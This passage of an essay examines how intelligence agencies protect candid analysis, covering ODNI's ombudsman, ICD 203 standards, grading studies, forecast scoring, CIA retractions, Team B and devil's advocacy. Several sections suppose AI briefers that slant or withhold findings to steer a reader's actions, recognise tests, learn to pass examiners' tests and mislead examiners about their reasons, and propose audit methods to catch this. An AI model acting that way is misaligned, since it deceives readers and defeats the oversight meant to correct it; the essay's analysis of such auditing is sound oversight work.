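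The pressure from below came from CIA managers. In October, two national intelligence officers wrote a memo giving alternative views on China, apparently the one associated with Christopher Porter. Officials told Zulauf that CIA managers had urged officers at the NIC to withdraw their support for it. Some of those officers were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. This is close to the classic case for an ombudsman, because managers could use their influence over an officer's career to sway the officer's judgment. The NIC still published the memo.

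Zulauf also had ODNI's evaluators grade the finished products from January to October 2020 against the analytic standards. They found no lack of objectivity and no politicization. He found the problems only by asking how drafts had changed before publication. A well-written paper can appear to meet the standards even if someone delayed it for weeks or removed an alternative view.

In his inquiry, Zulauf did not interview Grenell or the members of Grenell's staff who had left, because they were no longer within his remit, and he spoke to nobody outside the intelligence agencies. The unclassified report therefore contains the analysts' complaints in some detail but no account from the policymakers who supposedly caused the pressure. ODNI's leaders said they had been trying to present the intelligence in a form the Trump administration would read. Zulauf thought some of their changes were probably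 justified, but the leaders had not consistently explained them to the analysts.

Ratcliffe accepted the recommendations, which included giving instructions in writing instead of verbally and explicitly banning the intimidation of dissenters. The election had been two months earlier, so the inquiry could no longer help anyone whose warning had been late.

### Withholding from fear and withholding for a purpose

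Zulauf wrote that analysts working on China seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies, and he summed up their attitude as "I don't want our intelligence used to support those policies". If he was right, they held back to influence policy rather than out of fear, and the standards forbid that as firmly as they forbid a director to distort a finding.

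The unclassified report offers little evidence. The sentence is Zulauf's paraphrase, introduced with "saying in effect", and he does not say how many analysts felt this way or name a paper they withheld. He also describes the differences between the work on China and on Russia as unintentional and gives reasons for them. The NIC had issued definitions of "influence" and "interference" for Russia in 2017 but had no equivalent for China, and the two groups of analysts had different information and worked at different rhythms.

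He did offer a plausible motive. Analysts remembered how officials had used intelligence to argue for the Iraq war in 2003, and some may have lost their objectivity because they felt they had to stop it from happening again. Some China analysts probably held back for this reason, but the report doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate how many, and it would be unfair to attribute every cautious judgment about China to politics.

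An ombudsman can help an analyst who withholds a finding out of fear, but one who withholds it for a purpose may already feel safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two analysts each value telling the truth at 10 points. The first sees a 30% chance of a 50-point penalty, an expected loss of 15, so she stays quiet. If an ombudsman cuts the chance to 10%, her expected loss falls to 5 and she reports her finding. The second stays quiet because she thinks her finding would help a policy that would do 20 points of harm, and since she expects no penalty, the ombudsman's protection doesn't affect her decision.

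Protection could even help the second analyst withhold evidence, since a manager who asks why she has written so little about China may seem to be pressuring her. Her superiors have to look at the evidence she left out, or give the question to someone who doesn't share her view of the policy. Zulauf made a similar proposal, that analysts on Russia and China spend time in each other's teams, though his stated aim was to make their definitions consistent.

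AI briefers could show a similar difference. A sycophantic model responds to the reader's opinion, but a goal-directed model, one whose answers depend on their predicted effects, might withhold a finding from a reader who would act on it in the wrong way. A test that changes only the reader's opinion would miss this withholding. The hospital experiment by Allen and Peterson, for example, varied the result the user wanted but not what the user would do with it.

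An agency could vary both. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a factory makes chemical weapons, and the agency asks a model for the probability in four situations. The results below are invented.

| What the model learns about the reader | Sycophantic model | Model that avoids causing strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hopes it is a weapons plant; will file the answer | 75% | 60% |
| Hopes it is not; will file the answer | 45% | 60% |
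| Hopes it is a weapons plant; will use the answer to justify a strike | 75% | 35% |
| Hopes it is not; will use the answer to justify a strike | 45% | 35% |

Real results would be harder to interpret. Mentioning a strike may suggest that the reader wants a yes, so a sycophantic model might raise its estimate. A model could also recognise the exercise as a test. And it would be appropriate for a model to warn, as a good analyst would, that 60% is weak support for bombing a factory, as long as it still gives 60% as its estimate.

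### Who the ombudsman answers to

ODNI's ombudsman reports to its Deputy Director for Mission Integration. Under ICD 203, he operates independently and must follow the ombudsman profession's standards of independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Curlee and Feinberg write that the Office of Mission Integration oversees both the President's Daily Brief and the NIC. An analyst who complains about either is therefore complaining about work that the ombudsman's own superior is responsible for.

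Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". Zulauf's report is some evidence against this, because he criticised a sitting director by name. But he wrote it at the request of a Senate committee, two weeks before a new administration took office. An ombudsman who criticised a director in the first year of a term, without a request from the Senate, would take a bigger risk.

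An ombudsman can hardly count on protection from a superior whom the director can easily remove. In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, dismissed the head of Mission Integration, very probably Will Ruger, whose duties included overseeing the president's daily briefing. Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026) covers Ruger's removal. The dismissal is not known to have had anything to do with a complaint.

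Curlee proposes that Congress give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections and a direct reporting line to the oversight committees, and require advance written notice before his removal. She would also have him review any dismissal of the NIC's chair or a national intelligence officer and send his findings to the committees. Under these rules, the director could still have fired the council's leaders after the Tren de Aragua assessment, but the ombudsman would have had to examine the reasons.

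A Democratic bill in the House would create a more modest version for the Department of Homeland Security. The department's intelligence ombudsman would be a senior career employee with no other post. The ombudsman would report to the under secretary for intelligence and take urgent concerns directly to Congress. The Ombuds Blog (2026) notes that the bill provides for confidential help but does not expressly mention independence, informality or neutrality. LegiScan's *US HB7435* (2026) lists the bill's referral to a subcommittee in February 2026 and no later action.

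The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would leave the ombudsman's reporting line much as it is. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a section that would write ICD 203's tradecraft requirements into law. That would make it harder for a director to weaken them, but the report's summary does not mention the ombudsman. The bill itself, the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would also replace the deputy directors with assistant directors whom the national intelligence director appoints. Unless ODNI also changed its directive, the ombudsman would probably report to one of these assistant directors.

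### The case for an adviser inside the chain

There are good reasons not to turn every ombudsman into an inspector general. An analyst who is unsure whether an edit was improper may want half an hour of advice, but she may say nothing if talking to the ombudsman automatically starts a case. An ombudsman inside the agency can also act quickly. If he persuades a manager to restore a caveat on Tuesday, the president may read it on Wednesday, whereas a formal inquiry would take months.

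Many disputes also begin without bad intent. Zulauf traced much of the 2020 quarrel to inconsistent definitions and to leaders who failed to explain their changes. He recommended that the ombudsman bring analysts and leaders together to talk. Leaders might speak less freely to an ombudsman whose notes go to Congress. Politicians could also use complaints selectively, as they later used Porter's dissent.

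These arguments support having an informal adviser, but not having him also investigate his own superiors. Under ODNI's directive, one person is supposed to be informal and to open inquiries when appropriate. These duties conflict, and an analyst can't be sure at the start of a conversation whether she will get an adviser or an investigator. It would be better to have an adviser who keeps confidences and a separate investigator with access to Congress, and to let the analyst choose between them except where the law requires a report. The government would have to pay for two offices, and some analysts would no doubt choose the wrong one at first.

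### What the public can learn about the office since 2025

Very little of the ODNI ombudsman's recent work is public. No ombudsman's report on the Tren de Aragua affair appears to have been published, although a classified one may exist. The CIA ombudsman's latest survey, which Shane Harris reported on, describes the mood at the CIA but gives almost no information about how many people complained or what happened to them afterwards.

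ODNI shrank from nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 to about 1,500 by mid-August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), and to roughly 1,300 in July 2026, according to Curlee and Feinberg. Pulte later announced a further cut of about 30%, but *The New York Times* doubted how far it had gone, according to the newsletter article *Estimating the estimators*. None of these sources reports how many people still work for the ombudsman.

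The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the community-wide survey of analytic objectivity to be run every year. For two years, five agencies must also run their own surveys and ask whether people took their concerns to an ombudsman. Annual training must now cover how to report bias and politicization, which could raise awareness above the 2022 figures.

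The same law requires an annual report to list every intelligence product that someone reported to ODNI's ombudsman in the previous year. Overseers could use the list to check whether complaints cluster around one subject or office. The list may also deter the analysts it is meant to help, because only a few usually work on any one paper, and a manager who sees its title can make a fair guess at who complained. Listing broader subjects instead of titles would protect analysts better but make it harder for Congress to look into a particular case.

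### An ombudsman for AI briefings

Neither an AI model nor a reader who likes a slanted briefing has a reason to complain. An office that waited for complaints about an AI briefer would hear mainly about briefings that readers disliked, some of which would be honest. The CIA ombudsman's duty to watch risky subjects continuously is therefore a better example to follow than the complaint procedure.

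The office could examine a random sample of briefings. If 5% of briefings are slanted, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of containing at least one. The examiner still has to recognise it, and Zulauf's experience with the finished papers of 2020 suggests that reading the text alone may not be enough.

The ombudsman would need the power to investigate how the briefing was produced. An agency should keep the model's instructions, the reader's question, the documents the software retrieved and every draft, and a record of who changed any of them. It should also keep a working copy of the model. Zulauf could not question officials who had left or find out who wrote the talking points, but an examiner with a stored copy of the model could enter the original question again months later, change one detail at a time and compare the answers.

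Confidentiality would mainly protect the staff. An analyst who notices that a system leaves out bad news about a favoured policy may be criticising a tool that her director has praised in public, so she needs the same protection as an analyst who reports a manager. The examiner's tests need some secrecy too, because if developers train a model on its answers to them, it may learn to do well on the tests while still slanting its briefings. Asking a goal-directed model in private why it left something out might not help, because it could have the same reason to mislead the examiner as it had to mislead the reader. The examiner should rely on the stored documents and the repeated runs before the model's explanation.

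The office would also have to be independent of the official who reads the briefings, the unit that runs the system and the company that built it. Each has something to lose from an unwelcome finding, as a deputy director does when the complaint concerns the daily brief. Control over the models that grade other models raises the same problem. Congress could require the examiner to report serious findings to its committees. It could also let the examiner send a correction to everyone who received the briefing, a power neither ombudsman has now.

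## Do written standards and grading make analysis more candid?

Written standards apply to every paper an agency publishes, whereas an ombudsman usually hears about a paper only if someone complains. An analyst can also point to the standards when a manager asks her to weaken a finding. ODNI's directive, ICD 203, requires agencies to grade finished papers against them.

### The rules that bear on candour

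ICD 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of method called tradecraft standards. Analysts may not shape their work to advocate for "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint".

Four of the tradecraft standards matter most for candour. Analysts must state how likely an event is and explain why they are unsure. They must assess plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects. They must explain how a judgment differs from what they published before, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome finding quietly. They must also be accurate, which under ICD 203 includes giving every judgment that would be useful to the reader, and they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

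This last rule comes close to banning self-censorship, but it covers only analysts who hold back for fear of being wrong. An analyst who drops a finding because it would anger the White House may be sure she is right. The independence standard could apply to her, though its wording fits advocacy better than the omission of a finding.

### Rewriting an evasive sentence

In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He took this as encouragement. The officer who drafted the report later said he had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

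ICD 203 gives such words fixed meanings. Analysts must choose from one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

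Suppose a draft reads: "The government could move to close the strait if tensions persist, but the situation remains fluid." Nothing that happens could prove this wrong. "Could" fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 90%, and there is no deadline. If the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance of a closure by the end of March, she could write:

"The government will probably close the strait by 31 March. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because two independent sources describe orders to the navy, but we have no reporting from the cabinet. In January we judged a closure unlikely, but the orders changed our view. The navy may instead be preparing to board individual ships. A recall of its minelayers would make this more likely."

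"Probably" now commits her to a probability between 55% and 80%, and the date lets anyone check the result. She states her confidence level in a separate sentence because ICD 203 forbids combining it with a likelihood.

The scale still leaves room to soften a judgment unnoticed. An analyst who thinks an event is 78% likely and another who thinks it is 56% likely can both write "probably". If a nervous manager talks the first one down to 60%, the paper's wording stays the same.

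### How evaluators grade a finished paper

Each agency runs its own evaluation programme. ODNI also reviews papers from across the intelligence community and reports its findings to Congress. Its evaluators use a rating scale that does not appear to be public. Tim van Gelder, whose research group has tested the scale, describes it as a 26-page document with four possible marks for most standards, from poor (0) to excellent (3). Two evaluators agree on the marks and write comments, and a third checks their work.

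The marks for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". They describe how the analyst states a judgment, so a clear forecast can earn the top mark before anyone knows whether it will come true. This helps candour, because an analyst who takes a reasonable risk does not have to wait to be proved right. But these marks have no numbers attached. Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI just adds up the scores for the other eight standards, but if it did, the maximum would be 24, accuracy would not count, and a paper with hopeless logic could still score 21.

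Evaluators also grade papers on their relevance to readers. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that ICD 203 gives relevance too little prominence by listing it fifth of nine tradecraft standards. Giving it more weight could lower the grades of papers on questions that officials would rather not ask, since those papers may look irrelevant to them.

### Would two evaluators give the same mark?

Grading does little to protect candid papers if the grade depends on the grader. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) tested this by having postgraduate students in London grade reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of the scale. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between reports rather than between graders. A value of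 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call values below 0.4 poor and those above 0.6 good.

In the first experiment, 41 students studied the scale for about half an hour and then graded 27 reports. Three students graded each report. Their agreement was only 0.29, and it fell to about zero when the researchers weighted some standards more heavily than others. In the second experiment, 36 other students first worked in small groups for 45 minutes to agree on marks for a practice report, then graded 13 of the original reports on their own. Agreement rose to 0.61 on the reports that three students had graded. The correlation between the students' marks and those of the researchers' own experts also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

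The training probably does not explain all of this improvement. The researchers had chosen the 13 reports on which the first students disagreed most, and extreme disagreement tends to shrink when reports are graded again. Students who had practised together also graded the same report, so they may have learned to agree with one another without learning to apply the scale as another group would. With so few reports, the 95% interval for the 0.61 figure is −0.10 to 0.89. The students came to agree more about how well a report handled uncertainty and alternatives, but not about its sources, its logic or the accuracy of its judgments.

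Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Better Together*. They gave two hours of training to 15 people who had experience marking essays, and had each of them grade the same 64 reports.

| Graders whose marks are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging helps because the graders' individual quirks partly cancel out. Under a standard formula, the average of k graders, each with reliability r, should have a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For r = 0.366, this gives 0.63 for three graders and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the researchers measured. They recommend at least three graders, which is also the number ODNI uses, although its evaluators discuss their marks rather than simply averaging them.

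Averaging graders' scores cannot remove a preference they all share. If three evaluators know that their director dislikes a conclusion and each takes a point off a report that reaches it, the average will be a point too low, and their close agreement will make it look trustworthy.

Grading could also make analysts less candid. Some graders felt that the scale rewarded headings and labels more than sound reasoning. One complained that a report could earn "fair" for stating a probability without explaining it, but lose marks for explaining it badly. Marcoci and colleagues warn that this could make analysts overcautious when they already feel pressed to support a preferred account. Professional evaluators may be more consistent than these graders, but real intelligence papers are harder to judge.

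### Grading the method or the result

An agency can hold analysts accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it proves right (outcome accountability). Grading papers against ICD 203 is mostly process accountability, which can encourage candour. An analyst who correctly gives events an 80% chance will see about one in five of them fail to happen, and she should not be penalised for that. Evaluators can also grade her method within days, while the outcome may not be known for years.

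Analysts who follow the standards may be no better at getting the answer right. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, say the agencies have placed a "massive institutional bet" on the idea that following process standards makes analysts more accurate. If the agencies are wrong, analysts could learn to write papers that get high marks but don't help anyone.

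Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, compared marks for rigor with forecast accuracy in 105 reports that trainee analysts wrote for a Dutch military course. Reports with successful predictions tended to have higher marks on the American scale, but the marks were only weakly related to how good the stated probabilities were. Reports that put the odds at 50–50 had lower marks than those with successful predictions. Able trainees may do better on both measures, so the study doesn't establish that enforcing the standards would improve anyone's forecasts. The researchers excluded 92 of the 248 reports they found because those were descriptive and had no forecast to check.

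One problem with outcome accountability is that politicians may demand more warnings after a missed attack and fewer after a false alarm. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, call this "accountability ping-pong", a term from Tetlock and Mellers, and suggest that a running score over many forecasts might reduce it.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst believes that a set of sanctions has a 70% chance of failing but writes 50% to be safe. Her score will be 0.25 whatever happens. If she had written 70%, her expected score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. The Brier score therefore rewards her for stating what she believes, which also makes such formulas candidates for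 rewards in AI training.

The difference is small, though. She would need to make about 84 independent forecasts of this kind before her expected loss from softening them was twice its standard error. A slightly worse average score will not worry her much if she thinks she could lose her job for giving her honest estimate.

### A record of Canadian caution

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011 and gave numerical probabilities only in internal versions of their reports. Experts from outside the unit later determined what had happened.

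The forecasts were very good. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.074, while always forecasting the overall rate at which the events occurred would have scored 0.240. Their main fault was too much caution, as their probabilities were on average about 8 percentage points too close to 50%. This underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

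This pattern would appear if analysts softened their judgments where a mistake would be most visible. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the need to defend forecasts to sceptical managers and readers may encourage caution. But the analysts may have believed their cautious numbers, in which case they were not censoring themselves. Junior analysts, who presumably had less protection, were not measurably more underconfident than senior ones. Managers also reviewed the forecasts, so some of the caution may have been theirs. An agency could investigate by asking each analyst for a private probability before her manager sees the draft, then scoring the accuracy of both that number and the reviewed one. If the private numbers were consistently more accurate, the agency would know that it was losing information in review.

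An agency could also adjust analysts' final probabilities. Mandel and Barnes found that moving forecasts further from 50%, such as from 75% to 90% or from 25% to 10%, reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it would probably work less well on new ones. Analysts who knew about the correction might also move their forecasts even closer to 50% to compensate.

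Vague wording is a bigger obstacle to scoring. Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 372 had no numerical probability because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Another 381 had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was not precise enough. The unit's accuracy still looked very good when the researchers assigned middling values to these cases, but an analyst could have avoided a bad score by writing such vague forecasts. In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes could score only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts and again found that the analysts were underconfident.

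Grading analysts' methods and scoring the accuracy of their forecasts therefore work best together. A rule like ICD 203's makes analysts write forecasts that someone can check, and a running score shows which analysts habitually soften them. Most agencies don't routinely track the accuracy of their forecasts (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*), so they don't know whether their analysts are too cautious.

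### The CIA's nineteen papers

On February 20, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 papers retracted or substantively revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the intelligence agencies, had selected them after reviewing hundreds of CIA reports from the previous decade. Internal reviewers led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed with the board.

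The stated reasons were that the papers fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. The agency released redacted versions of three papers, which covered women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020).

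The CIA used some language from ICD 203 when it objected to work that served a particular "audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". But it described the three papers as departing from "the President's expectations". It did not identify any tradecraft standard that the papers had failed or publish any grades, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

Brian O'Neill, the former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief who wrote in The Contrarian, read the three papers and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advice. He argues that a politically sensitive subject is not evidence of bias. Stabile (2026) reports in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that other former officials said the papers simply reflected the priorities of past administrations. But the contraception paper dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term, so that explanation doesn't fully separate the papers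 from his own priorities.

Stabile, a doctoral student and strong critic of the administration, defends the extremism paper in detail. The paper dealt with supporters of two groups named in Trump's 2018 counterterrorism strategy. Stabile adds that it foreshadowed the case of Dallas Humber, who played a key role in recruitment and propaganda for a terrorist network and received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025. One case cannot establish a trend, and a correct judgment can rest on poor method, but if the method was poor, the CIA should have been able to explain the flaws.

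There is a reasonable case for such reviews. O'Neill accepts that agencies routinely re-examine old work, and analysts can show a political preference in the subjects they choose as well as in their conclusions. Some of the other 16 papers, which outsiders have not seen, may have been bad. But the board was not obviously neutral. Stabile notes that Trump's appointees to it include Devin Nunes, a former congressman who became prominent by disputing the agencies' findings on Russia and the 2016 election, and Katie Miller, the wife of Stephen Miller, the White House adviser whose question led to the Tren de Aragua assessment.

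Two of the standards can also conflict when governments change. Analysts in 2021 had to write papers relevant to their readers, but later officials with other priorities can treat that relevance as evidence that the analysts were serving an agenda. Following a standard therefore doesn't protect an analyst if its meaning depends on who becomes president later.

Searching a large collection for failures can also turn up sound papers by mistake. If a board read 400 sound papers and its method wrongly failed 5% of them (both numbers are invented), it would find about 20 to retract. The CIA could have made a stronger case by mixing the 19 papers with similar ones that nobody had criticised and having several trained evaluators grade them all without knowing which were which. If the 19 scored no worse than the others, the charge of poor tradecraft would be hard to defend.

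ICD 203 gave the critics some help, because O'Neill could use recognised professional criteria to explain why he found the charge unconvincing, but it did not stop the director from withdrawing the papers. O'Neill expects analysts to respond by hedging and avoiding judgments that might bring trouble. Nobody has yet measured this, but a running score of forecasts could help detect it if forecasts on sensitive subjects moved closer to 50% after the retractions and became less well calibrated.

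### The paper nobody wrote

Evaluators usually see only the finished text, so those who graded the 2020 papers for Barry Zulauf missed the disputes over editing and delay that he found in his interviews.

Doubts can also be dropped before they reach a draft. Marcoci and colleagues recount an exchange about Curve Ball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only American intelligence official who had met Curve Ball told the CIA that he might not be credible. A manager on the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", though he added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. If a later paper described Curve Ball as reliable, an evaluator who read only that paper could not have known that anyone had doubted him.

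ICD 203's rule about explaining changes has a similar gap. Analysts who write daily reports must note any change in their judgments but need not confirm that a judgment is still the same. An analyst who has privately become more pessimistic since last week can say nothing, and an evaluator will probably assume her judgment hasn't changed.

If an analyst never writes a paper on a difficult subject, there is nothing to grade, and her office's average score may even rise. Suppose the office publishes eight easy papers that average 20 points out of 24 and two difficult ones that average 14, for an overall average of 18.8. If its analysts stop writing about the difficult subjects, the average rises to 20.

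To notice the loss, someone outside the office would need to list in advance the questions the office should answer, and then find out why any went unanswered.

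## Does assigning someone to disagree bring out real doubts?

An agency can try to draw out unwritten doubts by assigning someone to object. An analyst who thinks sanctions are failing may not dare to write that, but if her chief asks her to attack the draft, she can make that case as part of the assignment. Nobody has to know whether she believes it, and she can drop it afterwards without having lost an argument.

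This cover has a cost, because colleagues who can't tell whether she means the objection can treat it as an exercise and move on.

### Who gets the job

In devil's advocacy, one person argues against one judgment, often for a single meeting. The role dates from 1587, when the Catholic Church began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The exercise takes little time and few people, and the advocate can be the analyst who has been holding back doubts.

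Competing teams study the same evidence and write separate assessments, so officials get a full alternative to compare with the first assessment. This takes more people and time.

A standing red team is a permanent group that challenges other people's judgments. The office they criticise doesn't decide their promotions, and they can raise a doubt for an analyst who would rather not put her name to it. But they may know less about the subject than she does, and colleagues may get used to ignoring them.

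Israel's military intelligence set up a review unit to challenge its estimates after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Hamas still took Israel by surprise in October 2023. That failure shows that having an official objector doesn't guarantee against surprise, but it doesn't prove the unit useless, since a challenge that corrects an estimate in time rarely becomes famous. The CIA created its Red Cell just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to write short, deliberately provocative papers. One that leaked in 2010 was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Few ordinary offices would have raised that question, though there seems to be no public measure of how often such papers changed a judgment.

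The 2004 intelligence reform law requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". That wording gives agencies considerable room to decide which judgments need a challenge, and they may well skip the ones that nobody wants to reopen.

### Team B

The best-documented case is a 1976 competition to assess Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a predecessor of the panel that picked the CIA's nineteen papers in 2026, thought the national estimates had been underrating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then director of central intelligence, delayed this by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again. Colby's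 successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

There were three outside teams, although people usually speak of a single "Team B". Two studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. They saw the same data as the government's analysts. Members of the advisory board helped choose the team members.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that there was real give-and-take on the technical questions, where the outsiders clearly helped, but little on Soviet objectives. The committee concluded that the board and Bush had drawn the objectives team from only one segment of opinion, so the outcome was "predetermined". That team also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to write alternatives to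 the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, and someone then leaked a one-sided account to the press.

Three senators on the subcommittee added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and said it had stifled more balanced views. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimates, because the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading. He compared the team to a hypothetical one in 1962 of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether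 it was accurate.

People still disagree about the report's substance. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), from a defence policy think tank, credits the report with exposing habits such as mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that an adversary thinks as they do. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes a prominent claim in the report, that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy US forces in a first strike. It argues that the Soviet Union probably could not have gained much politically from this ability, even in theory.

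Moynihan has a point, since a panel of people who already accept an estimate won't challenge it much. But the board had a view before it chose the critics. A team selected for thinking the estimates too soft would very likely have called them too soft whether they were or not, so an official could learn something from its arguments but almost nothing from its conclusion. The board could have reduced this problem by also appointing a team that thought the estimates too alarming and giving it the same data. Wallop came close to this when he asked for separate teams to each make the best case the evidence allowed.

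The exercise also did little about self-censorship. Its best-known members were outsiders who already held strong views and were free to express them. It did not require anyone to ask analysts inside the agencies whether they privately shared those views. If Hart was right, it also gave analysts with milder views a new reason to keep quiet.

### How people react to an assigned critic

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic affects listeners as much as someone who really disagrees. She describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to pay an injury victim for pain and suffering. They chose from eight ranges, the lowest being $1 to $75,000 and the highest above $525,000. All of them wanted to pay less than $150,000.

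The researchers had scripted the messages that each participant read. In one version, everyone agreed with the participant. In another, one person argued for high compensation and appeared to mean it. In a third, the same person made identical arguments after the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded those thoughts.

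People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, split fairly evenly between the two sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. When she was a devil's advocate, the group either did not know what she believed, knew that she disagreed with the position she was arguing, or knew that she agreed with it. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate led participants to think of significantly more or better solutions, but the sincere dissenter did.

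The most relevant case here is the advocate who was known to believe her own argument, because an analyst could also use the role to express a real doubt, though the analyst's colleagues may not know the doubt is real. The advocate said the same words and held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter, but was less effective because she had been asked to object. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone playing a part differently, partly because they can't persuade her to change her mind.

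Other experiments also suggest that real disagreement works better than an assigned critic, though not that assigned critics are useless. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and others had a real minority. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement counteracted this better than the devil's advocate did.

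Disagreement can help a group even when every member is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave groups a problem they could solve only by combining facts that different members held. Groups that began in agreement on a poor option hardly ever solved it. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when nobody had started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), apparently a working-paper version of the same research, describes 135 three-person groups deciding which of four candidates to hire.

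An assigned critic may work best where real disagreement already exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that the tendency to keep putting money into a failing choice fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate, possibly because the role gave the minority permission to press its case. A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

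Nemeth's dissenters read from a script, so her experiments measured how listeners responded to an objection. They could not show whether assigning someone the role makes her reveal a doubt she would otherwise have kept to herself. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, gives a reason to expect less than full candour, since an assigned advocate gains little by pressing hard and can let the consensus win. An analyst who fears for her career has even more reason to choose a harmless objection, which gives her chief a devil's advocate but keeps the doubt that matters out of the paper.

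### Letting a machine say it

Software could better protect a frightened analyst by presenting her doubt as its own. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random, and the junior held the minority view.

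In one condition, a language model joined the chat after every eight messages and questioned the emerging consensus. In the other, the junior could also send the model a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. Because the model also kept posting its own objections, the seniors could not tell which ones came from the junior.

Juniors participated more with the private route, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The researchers had expected it to feel safer. The atmosphere and satisfaction improved when the model only raised its own objections.

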